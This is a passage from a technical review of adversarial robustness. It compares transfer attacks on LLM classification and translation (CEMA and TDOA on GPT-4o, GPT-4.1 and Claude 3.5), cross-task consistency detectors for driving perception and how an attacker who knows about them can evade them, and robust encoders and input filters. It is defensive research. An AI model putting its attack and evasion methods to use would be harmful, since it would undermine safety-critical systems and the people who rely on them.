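Wang and colleagues do not report BLEU on unaltered texts or say which reference translations they used. SST5 and Emotion are English classification datasets, so the reference was probably the victim's own translation of the original text, which would make the clean score 1. On that assumption, CEMA cut BLEU on film reviews by 0.86 for bundle A. Adding this drop to CEMA's source similarity of 0.93 gives an S of 1.79, but the sum means little because similarity is calculated from vectors and BLEU from exact word matches.

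The nearest thing to a harmless edit in the paper is a baseline for large language models, which deletes the last letter of a random 40% of the words. One prompt asked the model to translate a text into French and Chinese and to label it. This was the outcome for ChatGPT-4o:

| Texts | Edit | Classification attack success | BLEU, French | BLEU, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Random deletion | 14.2% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
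| Emotion | CEMA | 32.1% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| SST5 | Random deletion | 15.3% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| SST5 | CEMA | 38.6% | 0.32 | 0.27 |

CEMA did more damage than random deletion in every comparison, including those on Claude 3.5. But if the clean BLEU is 1, random deletion accounts for between 47% and 90% of CEMA's effect on translation across the two models. The paper does not match the size of the two kinds of edit, so the rest of the effect could come from better-chosen edits or from more of them. A language model may also translate the same sentence differently on a second run, and measuring how much this lowers BLEU would require translating the unaltered texts again.

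CEMA's results with fewer queries point the same way. On film reviews, bundle A gave these results:

| Queries | Sentiment attack success | Translation BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 73.6% | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 87.6% | 0.10 |

A substitute trained on ten texts can't have learned much about the victim, and its attacks succeed on sentiment about half as often as those from a substitute trained on 100 texts. Yet the translation score is almost as low with ten texts as with 100. Most of the fall in BLEU may come from editing the text at all, while label changes depend more on which words the attack chooses.

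Another test in the paper weakens the explanation that CEMA exploits a deep distinction between texts. Replacing mT5's vectors with one-hot encoding, which records categories without learned meaning, left average success and BLEU almost unchanged.

A convincing control would apply random edits of the same kind to the same number of words, keep only the edits that people judge harmless, and have bilingual readers rate the translations. If the translations of CEMA's texts were still clearly worse, the attack would have damaged translation itself.

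### Newer language models

ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are no longer current. TDOA also covers GPT-4.1, but its main tests on language models include only classification. With one altered version of each text, it changed the label on 45.5% of Emotion texts and 41.4% of SST5 texts, averaged across GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When it had five attempts per text and needed only one to succeed, both rates rose to about 69%.

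Three papers address related questions. *SEP-Attack* (2026) counts only a few recent transfer attacks on text, all of which use several models together to build their examples. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) stresses that tests of text models must check meaning and fluency as well as label changes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues that search systems, reward models (which score other models' answers) and text generators have similar weaknesses, and illustrates this with successful attacks on each. Similar weaknesses would make cross-task transfer plausible, but fooling each type of model with separate examples does not show that one altered text fools them all.

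## Defences and the design of multi-task systems

A system that runs several tasks on the same input can catch attacks by comparing the outputs. If an altered image hides a pedestrian from a car's object detector but a segmentation model still outlines the pedestrian, the outputs conflict, and the car can slow down. This only works if the attack rarely defeats both tasks on the same images.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and the system raises an alarm if either one reacts. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks. If the same inputs defeat both, they miss 10% together and the second check adds nothing. For a correlation of r between the misses, the share that gets past both is

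0.01 + 0.09 · r

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. Ordinary errors are a poor guide to this correlation, because an attacker who knows both checks will look for inputs that defeat both. The second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly reacts to 5% of clean inputs, the pair reacts to between 5% and 10%.

A system that compares two outputs with each other can catch even an attack that defeats both tasks, provided that the wrong answers differ.

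### Comparing boxes with outlines

Chen and colleagues built such a comparison for driving images. It counts how many objects a detector and an instance segmentation model agree on. Two objects match if they have the same label and the IoU of their boxes passes a threshold, such as 50%. If the detector reports N_det objects, the segmentation model reports N_seg, and M of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg, which simplifies to

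C = 2 · M / (N_det + N_seg)

If the detector reports 10 objects, the other output contains 8, and 7 match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, of which only 4 match, C falls to 8/48, or 0.17. The system flags an image when C is below a chosen threshold.

Chen's 11 models form 30 pairs of a detector and a segmentation model. Chen and colleagues attacked each model on 1,000 images and ran all of them on every altered set. The table gives the mAP of four of them, with the source of the attack in the column headings:

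| Target model | Clean | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin | GCNet, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 (detection) | 28.7 | 0.01 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin (detection) | 31.8 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 22.4 |
| GCNet, ResNet-50 (segmentation) | 20.1 | 0.62 | 10.7 | 0.01 | 13.3 |
| Mask2Former, Swin (segmentation) | 21.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 2.8 |

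For three of the four targets, an attack from a model with the same backbone and a different task did more damage than one with the same task and a different backbone. The exception was the Swin detector, where RetinaNet's examples did more damage than Mask2Former's. Mask2Former was the weakest source against all ten other models, so the exception may reflect a poor attack.

The full results show the same pattern. Examples built on the four detectors with ResNet backbones lowered the scores of the four ResNet segmentation models by an average of 89%, but lowered those of the two detectors with transformer backbones by 60%. In the other direction, examples built on the ResNet segmentation models lowered the scores of the ResNet detectors by 68% and that of Mask2Former by 56%.

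Chen and colleagues found that the best pairs of models for catching attacks had similar designs and ResNet backbones, rather than different backbones. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a random attacked image has a lower consistency score than a random clean one. The AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs, above 95% for most, and 99.9% for the best. Similar models produce closely matching outputs on clean images. Under attack, both fail, but they detect different nonexistent objects in different places, so their outputs match far less.

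Similar models are good at detecting an attack but bad at recovering from it, because neither output is usable. With different backbones, detection is less reliable, but one of the outputs is more likely to be correct. Detection is enough for a spam filter, which can drop a suspicious picture, but a moving car still needs a usable estimate of where the road is.

The score also covers the whole image, which can hide the loss of a single object. If both models find the same ten objects and an attack removes one pedestrian from the detector's output, C is 18/19, or 0.95. That is higher than the 0.91 that one of the pairs averaged on clean images. In a scene with only two objects, losing one would lower C to 0.67. Chen and colleagues did catch a local attack on the road, where a printed stop sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres but not the segmentation model. Checking each object separately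 would be safer in crowded scenes.

They give a detection rate of 99.9% for one of the best pairs but do not report how many false alarms the system raises at a fixed threshold, so it is hard to judge whether a car could use the detector.

### An attacker who knows about the comparison

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimises against both models and tries to keep their outputs consistent. Counting matches gives no useful gradient, so the attack uses a stand-in, the cosine similarity between the two models' raw object proposals. It maximises

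β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

where L_con is that similarity and β sets its weight.

| Attack | Detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both losses | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both losses and consistency | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The attacker made the outputs much more consistent while doing only slightly less damage. The AUC fell as β rose, but was still 0.95 at a β of 0.995, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective. However, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed two normal curves of equal width, it would catch about 75% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and only 50% at 1%.

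The mAP values match those of RetinaNet with a PVT transformer backbone and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50. The test therefore does not show how pairs with the same backbone, which did best against ordinary attacks, would perform against this one. The attacker also did not choose a false scene in advance and push both models towards it. CRAFT came close to this on Florence-2, where it produced the same false object in all four tasks on nearly half of the images, so comparing the four outputs on those images would reveal no conflict.

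### Comparing edges

Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, had earlier tried a comparison on a driving model with one encoder and two heads, for segmentation and depth. Objects usually have edges in the photograph, the segmentation map and the depth map at the same places. The detector measures how similar the edges are in each of the three possible pairs, and raises an alarm if at least two pairs fall below their thresholds. Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of clean images would cause a false alarm. These are the shares of images attacked with PGD that the detector caught, by the root-mean-square size of the perturbation in brightness levels:

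| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
| Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

At the smallest perturbation sizes on KITTI, the detector flagged attacked images about as often as clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD attacks of 4 levels or less can badly mislead the network without being detected.

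Their results only weakly support the idea that the second task exposes the attack. On Cityscapes, under FGSM, the full detector caught an average of 75% of images over the six sizes, while comparing only the depth map's edges with the photograph's caught 73%. The detector also flagged 99% of Cityscapes images with random noise at 4 levels, so a noisy camera at night could push false alarms well above 5%. The system processes 20 images per second, so even a 5% rate would mean one false alarm every second on average, unless it required several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm.

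Klingner and colleagues also rewarded the attack for keeping the edges consistent, which changed detection rates by at most 3 percentage points. They conclude that an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the detector. However, they tried only two weights for this reward, and Chen's attack became harder to detect as that weight grew.

### Making the shared encoder robust

A designer can also try to prevent the errors at their source. Attacks on pretrained encoders work by moving an image's embedding far from its clean value. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained an encoder to resist exactly this. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes the encoder φ to minimise

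max over z of ‖ φ(z) − φ_orig(x) ‖²

where z is any image within the perturbation budget of x, and φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder. PGD finds the worst z at each training step. Because the loss also keeps clean embeddings near their original values, a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. The fine-tuning needs no labels and costs about 0.2% as much as training CLIP.

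Reducing how far an attack can move the encoder's embedding should protect every task that uses the encoder. If a head's output changes by at most K times as much as its input, an attack that moves the embedding by a distance d moves the output by at most K · d. A smaller d therefore limits the damage to any head, though a sensitive head, with a large K, benefits less.

The table compares FARE with TeCoA, an older method that trains CLIP to classify adversarial ImageNet pictures correctly. LLaVA wrote the captions and answered the questions. The classification scores are averages over 13 datasets. All attacks used full access to the model and a budget of 4/255.

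| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

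One fine-tuned encoder helped on all three tasks, but under attack the stronger FARE model's scores were only 40% to 53% of its scores on clean images. Accuracy on clean images also fell, and on some datasets it fell much more than the average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it dropped from 62.6% to 18.3%.

FARE did better against attackers with narrower aims or less access. In 150 attempts to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, the attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with the stronger FARE model. On adversarial images built using OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with that same encoder and 108.8 with FARE. But Schlarmann and colleagues published the robust encoders, so an attacker could build examples on those instead.

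### Newer robust encoders

TeCoA does well on the classes it has seen in training, and FARE does better on unfamiliar ones. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains one encoder of each kind in parallel and merges them by keeping a running average of their weights. Encoders trained for different objectives diverge, which makes such averages unstable, so the training also keeps the two encoders' outputs on clean images close to each other. Nguyen and colleagues report that the merged encoder beats both individually trained ones in classification and in vision-language tasks.

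Fine-tuning the encoder alone can yield only small gains over FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports gains of 1.8 points in captioning and 1.4 percentage points in question answering at a budget of 8/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses web images and their texts instead of ImageNet labels. With 100,000 such pairs, a smaller CLIP encoder averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images from 14 datasets and 33.6% under the paper's strongest attack, though the budget was only 1/255.

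Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust it can become. They dropped this requirement and trained LLaVA with large encoders that had been trained on adversarial examples throughout pretraining on web images and text. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7% over encoders that developers can swap in without retraining the language model. Some of the gain probably comes from the encoders' size and training data. Developers also lose FARE's main convenience, because they have to retrain the language model.

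Adversarial training of the complete system helped only when the encoder was already robust. It made LLaVA worse on both clean and attacked images when training started from ordinary CLIP, but added 1.9 points in captioning and 4.3% in question answering when it started from a robust encoder. This suggests that a developer should make the encoder robust before training the parts that depend on it.

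Researchers have applied similar ideas to other components:

- *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder to withstand altered text and combines it with FARE's image encoder.
- *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds trained tokens to DINOv2's input and reports comparable classification and segmentation scores on clean images.
- *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds that robust CLIP and DINO encoders match human judgements of image similarity better than the originals do, so robustness does not always cost accuracy.

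A model that resists small perturbations may still handle other changes poorly. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with natural variation, across classification, segmentation and question answering.

### Filtering the image first

If retraining is impractical, a developer can alter each image before the encoder receives it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, and then blurs the result. With levels at 0, 127.5 and 255, values of 100 and 103 both become 127.5, so a change of 3 often disappears.

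The filter was tested on a frozen DINOv2 encoder with four tasks. The attack was SIA, with a budget of 3/255 and separate perturbations for each task.

| Filter | Images | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error | Retrieval mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 94.9 | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| None | Attacked | 0.4 | 21.3 | 4.11 | 0.6 |
| Blur only | Clean | 90.8 | 71.2 | 0.68 | 82.1 |
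| Blur only | Attacked | 69.7 | 57.5 | 0.92 | 75.1 |
| Three levels and blur | Clean | 90.8 | 72.1 | 0.68 | 77.1 |
| Three levels and blur | Attacked | 79.6 | 64.6 | 0.80 | 71.7 |

Blur alone accounts for most of the recovery, and it outperforms the full filter in retrieval. The loss of accuracy on clean images also varies by task. On PaliGemma, the full filter lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 90.9% on yes/no questions, but from 72.7% to 56.8% on questions about numbers.

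Belousov and colleagues report that an attacker who knows about the filter lowers classification accuracy by only another 2.2 percentage points. However, their attack imitates the filter's rounding but not its blur. Blur is a weighted average with an exact gradient, so an attacker could easily include it, and the filter has not been tested against such an attacker. Malik and colleagues found that random changes to the image can also protect an ordinary LLaVA model well, but they assumed that the attacker does not know which changes the user will apply.

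### What each design costs

| Design | Extra computation | Cost on clean images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backbones | Three times the parameters for Zhang's three NYUv2 tasks | Possible loss of the accuracy gained from sharing | An attacker with access to every network can still attack all tasks |
| Robust shared encoder | One fine-tuning run, none in use | 8% to 16% of the score with the stronger FARE model | About half or more of the clean score lost at 4/255 |
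| Consistency check | Little, if both tasks already run | False alarms | Small perturbations and errors that agree |

Separate backbones help most against an attacker who has only one of them. In Zhang's tests, the balanced joint attack did only about a third as much damage to separate networks when it was generated on a different model. The transfer between Chen's ResNet models suggests that this benefit would shrink if the separate backbones had the same design and pretraining.

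For a car that already runs both models, the consistency check adds the least memory and computation. Chen and colleagues compare it with RobustDet, a method for making a detector robust. Their two models together take up 350 MB and process 20 images per second, while RobustDet takes up 643 MB and processes 11. They also report detection rates of 99.9% for the check and 19% for RobustDet, but these measure different things, because RobustDet has to identify objects correctly under attack, whereas the check only has to detect that something is wrong.

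A robust encoder and a consistency check could complement each other, since the encoder works best against small perturbations and the check against large ones. Klingner and colleagues propose such a combination as future work. The combination would need its own test, because an encoder that limits the damage may also make the remaining errors more consistent and harder to detect. Choosing less fragile tasks or training on joint attacks may also help, but these measures need testing too.

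### What a robustness test should report

A test of a defence should first report each task's score on clean images, with and without the defence. It should then report each task's score under attack, and how often an altered image causes each task, at least one task, or all tasks to fail. The thresholds for failure should be chosen beforehand.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the scores. A single-task attack may leave other tasks almost untouched, so a thorough test would include:

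- an attack on each task separately, and one that spares the other tasks;
- a joint attack with balanced gradients;
- an attack on the encoder's features, which requires no knowledge of the tasks;
- a targeted attack that pushes every task towards the same false answer;
- transferred examples from the public version of the encoder and from any published robust version.

The attacker in the test should know every part of the defence, including filters, thresholds and consistency scores. The report should give the number of attack steps, because a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 10,000 steps after finding that attacks of 500 steps were much less successful. Noise of the same size as the perturbation should serve as a control.

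For a system with an alarm, the most useful measure is the share of images on which a task fails and no alarm sounds. The tester should set the false-alarm rate on separate clean images, including some taken at night and in bad weather, and then measure this share at several perturbation sizes. Suppose attacks of 4 levels cause a failure on 60% of images and attacks of 16 levels on 95%. Klingner's detection rates on KITTI were 31% at 4 levels and 96% at 16. If the detector catches failures as often as other attacked images, undetected failures would occur on 41% of images at 4 levels and 4% at 16. An attacker would choose the smaller perturbation, so testing only at 16 levels would greatly understate the risk.
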